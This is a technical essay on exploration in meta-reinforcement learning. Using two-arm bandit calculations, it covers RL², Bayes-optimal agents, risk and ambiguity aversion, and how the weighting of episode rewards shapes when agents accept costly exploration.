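# Exploration incentives and risk aversion in meta-reinforcement learning agents

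## How an agent learns to explore across repeated attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one within a few attempts. The agent learns both how to act and how to explore, including which untried options to test in an unfamiliar task, how early to test them, and what losses to accept in doing so. Some agents test options readily, while others settle for the first one that gives a reward. Much of the difference comes from training decisions, such as how many attempts the agent gets at each task, which attempts count towards its reward, and whether anything penalises variable or harmful outcomes.

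Meta-reinforcement learning builds on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. The agent, now usually a neural network, observes the state of an environment such as a maze or a simulated robot. It then takes an action and receives a number, the reward, along with the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into a choice of action, often by giving each available action a probability. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its policy, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Experience is usually divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from a start state to an end, such as one run through a maze.

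The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest setting in which exploration matters. At each step, the agent pulls one of several arms whose rewards it does not fully know. Suppose there are two arms, and the agent knows that the first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 at every pull in 30% of tasks and 0 at every pull in the rest, and the agent can find out which kind of task it is in only by pulling that arm. For a single pull, the first arm is better, because the second gives 0.3 on average. Pulling the second arm anyway to learn its reward is called exploration, and pulling the arm that looks best on current knowledge is called exploitation.

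### Learning at two speeds

Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the leading agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, compared with two hours for a human player. These agents also had to learn each new game from scratch.

Meta-reinforcement learning uses two learning processes. The slow outer loop changes the agent's weights over a great many tasks, which is called meta-training. The fast inner loop adapts the agent to its current task. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) illustrate the split in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* with a robot chef. Because kitchens have different layouts, the robot practises in many training kitchens before it is sold. Its weights can store knowledge that applies in all of them, such as how to use a stove, but once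 it arrives in a customer's kitchen, it has to find out where the pots are and remember.

Fast learning happens within a trial, which is a sequence of episodes on the same task during which the agent keeps its memory. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) calls this a "meta-rollout", while *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls it an "episode" and uses "trial" for a single pull.

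Duan's and Wang's papers, both from November 2016, describe essentially the same design, and Duan's name for it, RL² (fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning), has stuck. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) count it as the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners, which they trace up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

### One trial, step by step

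One task in Duan and colleagues' paper is a maze of 5 by 5 cells. The agent receives images, not a map, and each trial has two episodes of up to 250 steps. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target, and loses 0.04 for every step and 0.001 for hitting a wall.

At the start of a trial, the training program picks one of 1,000 combinations of layout and target position and resets the network's memory. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that equals 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. At the first step, placeholders replace the action and reward. The network is recurrent, meaning its memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next. The network updates the hidden state with the new inputs, then uses it to compute a probability for each action. The program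 samples an action from these probabilities, the maze returns a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the target or runs out of steps.

Then the flag switches to 1 and the agent goes back to a start position in the same maze. The hidden state is not reset, so the network still has whatever it recorded about the target's location in the first episode. The program resets the hidden state and samples another maze only after the second episode.

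The weights stay fixed throughout the trial. They change afterwards, when a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm processes a large batch of trials. (Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update can shift the policy.) The quantity it tries to increase is the expected return of the whole trial:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task} \sim p}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

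Here θ stands for the weights, p for the distribution of tasks, H for the number of episodes in a trial, T for the number of steps in an episode and r_t for the reward at step t. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one.

What matters most in this formula is that the sum runs straight across the boundary between episodes. A search that locates the target in the first episode costs 0.04 a step and can earn that back in the second. Weights that produce useful searching therefore tend to score higher, and the updates favour them, without anyone having written an exploration rule. (Designers can also count the episodes' rewards differently, which changes how much the agent explores.)

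The agent improved between attempts, but not consistently. In the best training run, successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. But in about 8% of the small mazes the second path was longer than the first, and the agent occasionally searched again for a target it had already found. Results also varied greatly with the random starting weights.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed bandit algorithms. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected 6.7 points on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, which is optimal for endless play with discounting, and 5.0 for random pulling. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 points, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. They then trained the same network to copy the Gittins choices, and it matched their performance. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning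 in the outer loop had failed to find it. When a trained agent explores poorly, the cause may be how training proceeded rather than the objective or the size of the memory.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn within a trial without changing its weights. They trained an agent on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. The agent lost less reward by choosing inferior arms than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the previous pull from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance.

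Wang and colleagues describe the result as a second learning algorithm that runs in the network's activity. The description is fair, but the effect is less strange than it may sound. As Beck and colleagues explain, a meta-reinforcement learning problem is equivalent to one larger problem in which part of the state, the identity of the task, is hidden. To do well, a policy has to depend on what has happened so far, and it often has to take actions that reveal which task it faces.

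The recipe is still in use ten years later. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent the same four inputs and trains it over trials of several episodes, but uses a different memory. This memory consists of a small model that takes a gradient step on its own prediction error at every time step, and a separate store that keeps a summary of each finished episode. The system succeeded more than half the time on families of simulated robot-arm tasks that were absent from its training. Some of METTA's weights change during a trial, so slow and fast learning can't be cleanly separated into fixed weights and changing activity. A more robust distinction is that slow learning carries over from one trial to the next, whereas the program resets fast learning.

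### Exploring within a trial and exploring across training

"Exploration" here refers to two processes, one of which the trained policy carries out within a trial. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this process with an eleven-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the target. For example, a payoff of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. Each trial lasts five pulls, and the target moves from trial to trial.

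A blind pull on one of the first ten arms earns 1.4 points on average. The eleventh arm averages 0.55, so a policy that looked only one pull ahead would never choose it, but it reveals which of the other arms is the target. The trained agent pulled it first and then pulled the target four times. This strategy earns 20.55 points on average, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms one by one until the target turns up. Meta-training had produced a policy that gives up some immediate reward for information and then uses it, so the first pull was not random.

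The other process is part of the training algorithm. The updates can favour pulling the eleventh arm only after the agent has pulled it in some trials, and early in training nothing in the network makes that action more likely. Training algorithms therefore add randomness to the agent's choices. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε. Wang and colleagues used an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours spreading probability over many actions. In their bandit experiments, they lowered its weight from 1 to 0 during training, so that by the end only reward shaped the policy.

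Beck and colleagues call this second process meta-exploration, because it searches among strategies for exploring. It can also use bonuses for reaching novel situations. Many of these bonuses encourage behaviour that is unwanted in the finished agent, which is one reason to phase them out. Random tries during meta-training can take place in a simulator or under supervision, but the policy still explores within trials after deployment, so its mistakes can happen in places such as a customer's kitchen.

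### Four reasons to avoid an option

An agent may avoid an option because it expects a low mean payoff, because it is averse to variance, because it is averse to unknown odds, or because a constraint rules the option out. These causes can produce the same behavior, but small changes to the two-arm bandit distinguish them.

With one pull left and the original numbers, the unknown arm has a mean reward of 0.3 and the known arm gives 0.5. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the known arm, even though it is not averse to risk. If the unknown arm gives a reward in 60% of tasks instead of 30%, the same agent switches to the unknown arm.

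Now set that share at 50%, so that both arms have a mean of 0.5. An agent that attends only to the mean is indifferent. A risk-averse agent, one that prefers a surer payoff to a more variable one with the same or a higher mean when it knows the odds, still takes the known arm. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, write a simple version of this preference as

$$Q(a) = \text{mean}(a) + \beta \cdot \text{variance}(a)$$

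where a is the option, Q its value to the agent, and a negative β means risk aversion. With β at −1 the unknown arm is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the known arm, which has no variance, keeps its 0.5.

Ambiguity aversion is a separate motive, in which the agent avoids an option because its odds are unknown. Grau-Moya and colleagues use transparent boxes of coloured marbles, where the player can count the blue marbles but doesn't know what a blue marble pays. In the bandit, suppose the agent has three estimates of the share of tasks in which the unknown arm pays, 30%, 50% and 70%. If it weights them equally, the mean is 50% and it is indifferent. An ambiguity-averse agent of the kind they describe values the arm by the lowest estimate, 30%, and avoids it. Evidence weakens this motive because the estimates converge as the agent learns. It does not remove a dislike of variance in the same way,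 since the draw of a marble stays random however well the player knows the box.

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected total reward given correct beliefs about which tasks are likely. Such an agent is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that standard meta-training tends to move agents with memory towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. If a meta-trained agent is averse to risk or ambiguity, the aversion therefore needs to be explained by something in its training.

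A safety constraint rules out actions regardless of their expected reward. If the unknown arm has a 1 in 100 chance of wrecking the machine and the designers tolerate only 1 in 1,000, the agent must not pull that arm, however large the reward. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) likewise separates safety from reward, defining safety as the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe region, given its current state and its beliefs about the task.

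An agent may avoid an action because its mean return is low, because the agent penalizes variance, because it holds a pessimistic belief, or because a constraint forbids the action. The difference matters when a wrong try does damage, since a large enough payoff can outweigh any of the first three reasons but not a constraint. Fast learning alone can't replace a constraint. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot whose learned procedure never touches a hot surface more than once, but this robot could still be burned the first time.

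## When a reward-maximising agent explores

With one pull left in the two-arm bandit, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the known arm. With more pulls, the unknown arm can become the better first choice, although nothing about the arms has changed. The first pull of the unknown arm brings 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, so a try costs 0.2. In 30% of tasks the arm turns out to pay 1, and the agent then gains 0.5 over the known arm on every later pull. In the other 70% the agent goes back to the known arm and loses nothing further. One try thus brings 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average for each pull still to come, and over n pulls its net value is

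$$0.15\,(n-1) - 0.2$$

This is −0.05 for two pulls and 0.10 for three, so exploring increases expected reward when n ≥ 3. It is best to explore on the first pull, because the known arm gives no information about the other one. An agent that waits loses the same 0.2 later and has fewer pulls left to recover it.

The comparison also works for a trial with no fixed end, if each pull counts γ times as much as the one before. The later pulls are worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) pulls at full value. A try is worthwhile when the later gain, 0.15 γ/(1 − γ), exceeds the initial loss of 0.2, which happens when γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. At γ = 0.99, the value Duan and colleagues used, the later pulls are worth 99 pulls at full value, so the try gains 14.85 for a loss of 0.2.

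Neither sum contains a reward for novelty or information. Exploring is worthwhile only because the agent gets to choose again in the same task. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) also observe that without retries, the best choice is whatever currently looks best. They use this observation to build a training objective that scores a policy by the best of M draws. Suppose that one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and that the second arm has a 0.75 probability of being the rewarding one. With a single draw, the best policy always picks the second arm and scores 0.75 on average. With two draws, the best policy picks the second arm three times in four, which raises the average score to 0.81. The worse draw doesn't lower the score because this objective takes the maximum reward, whereas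 the earlier two-arm calculation takes the total.

Novelty bonuses, the more familiar way to encourage exploration, can fail to produce it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an environment in which the agent can either make an inspection or keep a random display running. The display keeps producing varied labels, so over a long enough horizon an agent given a bonus for rare observations receives a larger total bonus from watching the display than from inspecting. Bonuses for surprising observations have a similar fault, because a random display stays surprising even when the agent knows the exact odds. An agent that maximises reward alone has no reason to watch the display, since nothing it sees there would improve a later choice.

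### Belief states and Bayes-optimal policies

To extend the calculation to other tasks, we need a record of what the agent has found out so far. Researchers call this the belief state. It gives a probability for every task that the agent might be facing, based on everything that has happened in the trial. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, write it as

$$b_t(R,T) = p(R, T \mid \tau_{:t})$$

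where R is the reward function, T is the rule by which the environment moves from state to state, and τ is the history up to step t. Before the first step, the belief equals the prior, meaning the shares in which the different tasks occur. Bayes' rule then updates it after each observation. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected total reward over the whole horizon by choosing each action from the current state and the current belief together.

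In the two-arm bandit, the belief is a single number b, the probability that the unknown arm pays. It starts at 0.3 and jumps to 1 or 0 after one pull of that arm. If V(b, m) is the most that the agent can expect from m remaining pulls, then

$$V(b,m) = \max\{\,0.5 + V(b,m-1),\;\; b\,[1 + V(1,m-1)] + (1-b)\,V(0,m-1)\,\}$$

The first entry is the value of pulling the known arm, which leaves the belief unchanged, and the second is the value of pulling the unknown arm, which reveals whether that arm is good. After that, the agent can expect m points from m pulls if the arm is good and 0.5m if it is bad. With three pulls left, the unknown arm is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and the known arm is worth 1.5, the same difference of 0.10 as before. The information has value here because the later terms depend on the belief, so no separate term is needed for it.

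A Bayes-optimal agent therefore doesn't try to learn everything. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the retitled version of Beck and colleagues' survey, illustrates this with the robot chef. The robot may know nothing about the decorations on the kitchen wall, but looking at them won't help it cook.

A Bayes-optimal agent performs worse than an agent that knows the task from the start. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The driver has to brake a few times to learn how the car responds, which makes the first lap slower.

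Zintgraf and colleagues measured this early loss in a small grid, where the agent had six episodes of 15 steps to find a goal hidden somewhere in a known area. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as a policy that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is much easier to compute but needed all six episodes to reach the same level. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one task at random from its belief and acts as though that task were the real one. So in the grid it walks to one guessed cell, then to another, and often crosses cells it has already checked. Their own agent, variBAD, learns to approximate the belief and passes it to the policy, and it matched the optimum from the third episode.

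Approximations of this kind are necessary because the exact calculation must assign a value to every belief the agent might reach, which is feasible only in very small tasks.

### Why meta-training tends towards the optimum

Standard meta-training doesn't compute beliefs, but Ortega, Wang and colleagues argued in *Meta-learning of sequential strategies* (2019) that an agent that fully maximises its training objective must behave Bayes-optimally.

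The two-arm bandit shows why. Suppose the unknown arm pays in about 300 of 1,000 training tasks. At the first pull, the agent's inputs are the same in every task, so it can't treat the good tasks differently from the bad ones. The unknown arm pays 0.3 on average, which is what an agent with a belief of 0.3 that the arm is good would expect. After a pull that pays 1, only the 300 good tasks are still possible, and the average reward over those is what an agent certain that the arm is good would expect. The average reward in training is therefore a sampled estimate of the quantity that a Bayes-optimal policy maximises.

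The agent's prior is therefore whatever mix of tasks its designers trained it on. Suppose that after training, the unknown arm gives a reward in only 20% of tasks. Trying it then lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.3 and raises it by 0.1 on each later pull, so trying it increases the expected total only when n is at least 5. An agent that learned on the original mix would still try the arm with three pulls, which would reduce its total reward on average.

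In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits with known solutions, each 20 steps long. In one of the bandits, each arm pays 1 with a hidden probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The optimal agent needs to remember only how often each arm has paid and failed. After s successes in k pulls, it estimates an arm's probability of paying as (s + 1)/(k + 2), which is 1/2 for an untried arm and 1/3 for an arm that has failed once. The agent needs the counts as well as the estimate, because an arm with five successes in ten pulls has the same estimate as an untried arm, but another pull of it would teach the agent less.

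Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. (For the bandits, the benchmark was the Gittins index, which is itself only an approximation over 20 pulls.)

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories by training a small extra network to translate one into the other and checking whether the outputs stayed the same. Translating the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's counts worked well. The reverse was less reliable, probably because the network keeps details that the counts discard. For example, the coin sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads produce identical counts but may leave the network in two different states.

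The match in outputs is better evidence than the match in memory, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had memories that mapped well onto the optimal agent's. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state.

These results come from small tasks in which the network could represent the optimal policy and training reached it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in harder tasks. When they replaced the network's memory with a window of the last few steps, short windows cut performance sharply. Agents with good memory can also fall short. Duan and colleagues' agent did so with 50 arms, and Norman and Clune found that standard meta-training can fail even in bandits when exploring means giving up immediate reward.

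### When a wrong try does damage

If the unknown arm in the two-arm bandit gives −10 instead of 0 in bad tasks, the first pull brings 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6.7 on average, which is 7.2 less than the known arm gives. Trying the arm still adds an average of 0.15 per later pull, because the agent drops it after one bad result. It takes 48 later pulls to recover the 7.2, so the agent breaks even at n = 49 and gains from n = 50.

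| Pulls per task | Known arm only | One try, bad arm pays 0 | One try, bad arm pays −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −6.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −5.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.15 | −0.85 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.15 | 25.15 |
| 200 | 100 | 129.65 | 122.65 |

At 50 pulls, exploring adds an expected 0.15 points to a total of 25. An agent that explores scores 14.5 instead of 25 in seven tasks out of ten, and 50 in the other three. Many people would turn this gamble down, but a Bayes-optimal agent takes it because it is risk-neutral.

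A larger loss only moves the threshold. If the bad arm pays −L, a try is worthwhile once

$$n > 1 + \frac{0.2 + 0.7L}{0.15}$$

A loss of 1,000 becomes acceptable at 4,670 pulls. No finite loss is large enough to rule out the try at every horizon.

With unlimited pulls, the −10 arm is worth trying once γ exceeds 48/49, or about 0.98. Duan and colleagues use 0.99, which is already above that threshold. Designers who raise the discount factor or add episodes to make an agent learn better can therefore also make it accept a serious loss, without changing the rewards. If they set the rewards of early episodes to zero during training, the agent loses nothing by trying the arm in those episodes.

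The calculation also assumes that −10 matches the real damage. Someone has to choose that number, and if the real damage is ten times worse, the agent will still explore as if −10 were correct.

### Task diversity, complexity and lifetime

One pull is enough to find the better arm in the two-arm bandit, but in most tasks the agent needs several tries to tell a good option from a bad one. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a bandit with noisy payoffs. One arm always pays 0. At the start of each trial, the program draws the other arm's mean payoff μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. The payoffs from individual pulls of that arm scatter around μ with standard deviation σ_l. σ_p measures how diverse the tasks are. σ_l determines how long the agent needs to learn which arm is better, and Lange and Sprekeler use it to measure task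 complexity. The agent's lifetime, T, is the number of pulls in a trial.

If the agent spends k pulls on the uncertain arm and then commits to whichever arm looks better, its expected total is

$$-k + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-k)\cdot\mu\cdot p(\hat\mu>0)\right]$$

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the k pulls. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average. During the remaining T − k pulls, the agent earns μ if its estimate is above zero and nothing otherwise. The best k is the one that makes this total largest, and it can be zero.

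The effect of diversity is easiest to see without noise, when a single pull reveals μ. With σ_p = 2, the uncertain arm is quite often the better one, and trying it raises expected total reward if the agent has at least 4 pulls. With σ_p = 1, the agent needs at least 14 pulls. With σ_p = 0.5, the uncertain arm has a positive mean in only about 2% of tasks, and the agent needs at least 237 pulls.

Noise raises these thresholds and creates a second reason not to learn. Even if the uncertain arm has a good chance of being much better, an agent that needs most of its lifetime to find out has too little time left to use the answer, so its best policy is to take the safe arm every time. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that behaviour should be fixed in advance if it works in every task or if it takes too long to learn.

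They then trained RL² agents across a grid of values for σ_p and σ_l, and counted how often each agent pulled the uncertain arm in tasks where it was the worse arm. The agents closely followed the theory, exploring in one region of the grid and always taking the safe arm in the other. The boundary between the regions was sharp, and agents with longer lifetimes explored in more of the grid.

Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on the same kind of task, close to that boundary, with a lifetime of 100 pulls and settings under which exploring was slightly better. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, while others explored it and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Near it, the two strategies yield almost the same reward, so training can produce either. The dangerous two-arm bandit at 50 pulls is also near the boundary, with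 the strategies yielding 25.15 and 25. Some training runs there would probably produce an agent that risks the −10 and others an agent that never does, so a cautious agent from one run is weak evidence that the next run will produce another.

A maze experiment showed the same dependence on lifetime in a more complex task. A 6 by 6 grid held three goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven places along the far edges. After reaching a goal, the agent returned to the start and could set out again. Agents with short training lifetimes walked to the small reward repeatedly. Those with longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lifetimes first searched for the large one. Agents also switched to the near goal when too few steps remained to reach a distant one.

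However, the agents adjusted poorly to lifetimes they had not trained on. Reward per step fell as the test lifetime got further from the training lifetime, whether longer or shorter. An agent that learned to explore for long lifetimes may keep searching in a short one. Lange and Sprekeler note that an agent often cannot know how long its lifetime will be.

They also discuss robots that learn in simulation and then adapt on real hardware. Designers would like that adaptation to be quick to avoid physical damage, which suggests training for a short horizon. But a short horizon favours fixed habits, so the robot explores too little to find the best policy. The dangerous bandit has the same trade-off. With a horizon of ten pulls, the agent avoids the −10 but also misses the good arm in the 30% of tasks that have one.

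### Exploration from a greedy objective

In all these calculations, later pulls make up for the reward lost by exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, expected that an agent would need to get credit for those later pulls during training in order to explore. They proposed that exploration arises without any bonus if tasks last long enough for information to stay useful, the agent can remember what it has found, and training credits an action with rewards from later episodes. They then removed these conditions one at a time.

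The agent is Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read a record of past actions, observations and rewards and output a value for each available action. It takes the action with the highest value. The training method, deep Q-learning, moves each value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A separate discount, γ_episode, applies between episodes. Its main setting was 0.9. At zero, an action's value doesn't include rewards from later episodes.

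The first test environment was a bandit with three arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a hidden probability. An episode is effectively one pull. After every episode, the program switches to a new task with probability 1/n, so a trial lasts n episodes on average. The second environment, Frozen Lake, is a grid with holes in it. An agent that reaches the goal in t steps gets a reward of 1/t, and one that doesn't reach it gets nothing. Rentschler and Roberts rescaled all scores so that random play scores 0 and an agent with full knowledge scores 1.

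| Average episodes per trial | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, ε-greedy | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.050 |

The size of the agent's memory also affected its score. In the bandit, the agent scored 0.704 with a window of 1,024 tokens (the units of text that the model reads), 0.792 with 256, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. In Frozen Lake, where each episode takes up more text, the score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

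Rentschler and Roberts measured reward, not exploration, so these drops cannot establish their reading that exploration disappeared. When a trial lasts one episode and the three arms look alike, every policy earns the same average reward, whether or not it explores. Thompson sampling's exploration rule doesn't change, yet its score also falls from 0.614 at 30 episodes to 0.092 at 3, because shorter trials leave less time to use what it finds. The trained agent's lead over Thompson sampling is more informative. It grows from 0.09 at 30 episodes to 0.23 at 3, as one would expect if training had fitted the agent's exploration to the length of the trial, since Thompson sampling ignores how much time is left.

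Surprisingly, the bandit agent did about as well as before in the third condition, which set γ_episode to zero. In Frozen Lake, the score dropped from 0.670 to 0.408 but was still well above random play.

To explain this, Rentschler and Roberts suggest an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. With a zero discount, the network in the bandit task learns to predict the next reward, and such a network normally predicts the mean. But if its output varied across contexts like a random draw from the range of plausible rewards, then taking the highest output would amount to Thompson sampling, and the agent would explore without having learned that exploration increases later reward. As evidence, they ran the zero-discount agent many times on the same bandit, each time with a different random history in its context. Its choices varied widely across runs at first and became more uniform as it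 gained experience.

This evidence is inconclusive, because an agent that always picks the arm with the best record would produce the same pattern. Its early choices would differ between runs because its records differ, and they would converge as evidence accumulated. Such an agent would also explore somewhat by accident in a bandit whose arms look alike at the start. If the hidden probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an arm that failed on its only pull has an expected chance of reward of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for an untried arm, so even an agent that considers only the next pull switches to the untried arm. Rentschler and Roberts describe the mechanism as empirical and without theoretical proof.

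Two features of the design also supplied exploration from outside the agent. All the training data came from uniformly random actions, which covered every arm evenly. Although the objective contained no exploration bonus, the agent never had to discover through its own choices that trying different arms increases reward. The experiment shows that a network can learn exploratory behaviour from such data, but not whether an agent that gathers its own data would learn it too.

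Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's context with random play before each test. They don't specify whether this play came from the task under test. If it did, part of the exploring was done before the agent made its first choice. If it came from other tasks, it still gave the agent a source of variation that it would have lacked with an empty context.

An earlier study by the same authors gives a reason to take this seriously. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake with a similar method, also on recorded data, but with no credit across episodes. Without forced exploration, that agent did poorly and tended to settle into inferior routes. They had to force random moves during the first twenty episodes of each test, gradually handing control to the model. Even then, most failures occurred because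 the agent didn't explore the whole map. It avoided the holes but walked the same loop until time ran out. Among other remedies, they proposed rewarding actions for what they make possible in future episodes. The later study did this through γ_episode, and the rise from 0.408 to 0.670 suggests that it helps when a search takes many steps.

The later agent also explored less in one Frozen Lake map than the scores suggest. Over ten runs, it spent 85% of its steps in the first three episodes on the start square and one neighbouring square, often walking into walls, though it ranged more widely later. It learned to avoid holes mostly by falling into them, which happened on about 9% of its steps in the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on.

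A bandit with a known arm would distinguish between the possible explanations. In the two-arm example, an agent that predicts the mean of the next pull values the unknown arm at 0.3 and never tries it. A Thompson sampler tries it with probability 0.3 at every pull until it knows whether the arm is good. The size of the loss makes no difference, because whenever the sampler draws a task where the arm is good, it acts as if the arm were safe. Within ten pulls it would have tried the −10 arm in 97% of tasks. A Bayes-optimal agent with ten pulls would never try it. Rentschler and Roberts did not run such a test. If pseudo-Thompson sampling explains their agent's behaviour, training it for a shorter horizon would not keep it away from a dangerous option.

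## Which episodes' rewards count

So far, every pull in the two-arm bandit has counted equally towards the agent's score. Designers don't have to train agents that way. Some applications allow a rehearsal, in which it doesn't matter how badly the agent does as long as it performs well afterwards. In others, the first attempt already matters. A training objective can reflect this by giving each episode a weight:

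$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, G_h\right]$$

Here H is the number of episodes in a trial, G_h is the total reward from episode h, and w_h is the weight on that reward. The weights determine how much reward the agent should give up to gain information, but they don't affect the tasks or what the agent observes.

### Four ways to score a trial

Cumulative accounting, the rule in RL², sets every weight to 1, so the agent bears the full cost of exploring.

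Another option is to discount between episodes, so that w_h = γ^(h−1). *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule alongside a separate discount for the steps within an episode, so the weight of the next episode doesn't depend on how long the current one takes. Under Duan and colleagues' single discount of 0.99 per step, by contrast, if the first episode ran its full 250 steps, rewards in the second counted for only about 8% as much as a reward at the first step.

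Jiang and colleagues trained on trials of up to three episodes, with a default discount factor of 0.6 between episodes. Values around 0.6 worked best in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, while 0.9 worked better in MineSweeper, where the agent has to work out the positions of hidden mines. Their trials end at the first success. Without discounting between episodes, an agent rewarded only for success would have little reason to succeed at the first attempt rather than the third.

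A third rule counts only the last episode. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, arrive at it by rewarding each episode for its improvement on the one before. Over three episodes with rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, the earlier terms cancel:

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

In training, however, they also applied a discount of 0.6 between episodes, so the terms don't cancel completely. For an action in the first episode, R₁ counts once in full and once at −0.6, for a net weight of 0.4. The agent therefore still had some incentive to do well in the first episode.

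Yang and colleagues compared this rule with a cumulative one. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the success rates were close (91.4% and 89.8%). In WebShop, the agent trained on improvements reached 100%, while the cumulative version hardly improved across attempts. These figures are for late attempts, which the last-episode rule trains for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may trail others in the first two episodes.

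Masked accounting gives the rewards from the first K episodes a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. Beck and colleagues write the general objective of meta-reinforcement learning this way. If there are H episodes in total, K = 0 gives cumulative accounting, and K = H − 1 counts only the last episode.

The two-arm bandit makes it possible to put a price on information under each rule, treating each pull as an episode. Knowing whether the unknown arm is good is worth 0.15 on average at every later pull. The most that the agent should give up on the first pull is therefore

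$$0.15 \times \frac{w_2 + w_3 + \dots + w_n}{w_1}$$

| Rule | Weight of pull h | Highest price, 3 pulls | Highest price, 10 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 1 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 0.9^(h−1) | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Discount of 0.6 | 0.6^(h−1) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Last pull only | 0 until the last pull, then 1 | no limit | no limit |
| First pull masked | 0 for the first pull, then 1 | no limit | no limit |

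Trying the arm loses 0.2 in expected reward on that pull if a bad arm pays 0. With a discount of 0.6, this loss is worth accepting only if the agent has at least six pulls, so an agent with three should stay with the known arm. Under this discount, the largest loss worth accepting never exceeds 0.225, however long the trial. The agent should therefore never try an arm that might pay −10, because the expected loss is 7.2. In the last two rows, w₁ is zero and there is no limit on the loss worth accepting.

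These figures apply to an agent that fully maximises its objective. Trained agents can deviate from them, as Rentschler and Roberts's zero-discount bandit agent may have done.

### How E-RL² masks rewards

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang et al., 2018) introduced E-RL², which adds masked accounting to RL². The agent plays k episodes of each training task, and the designers label p of them as explore episodes and the other k − p as exploit episodes.

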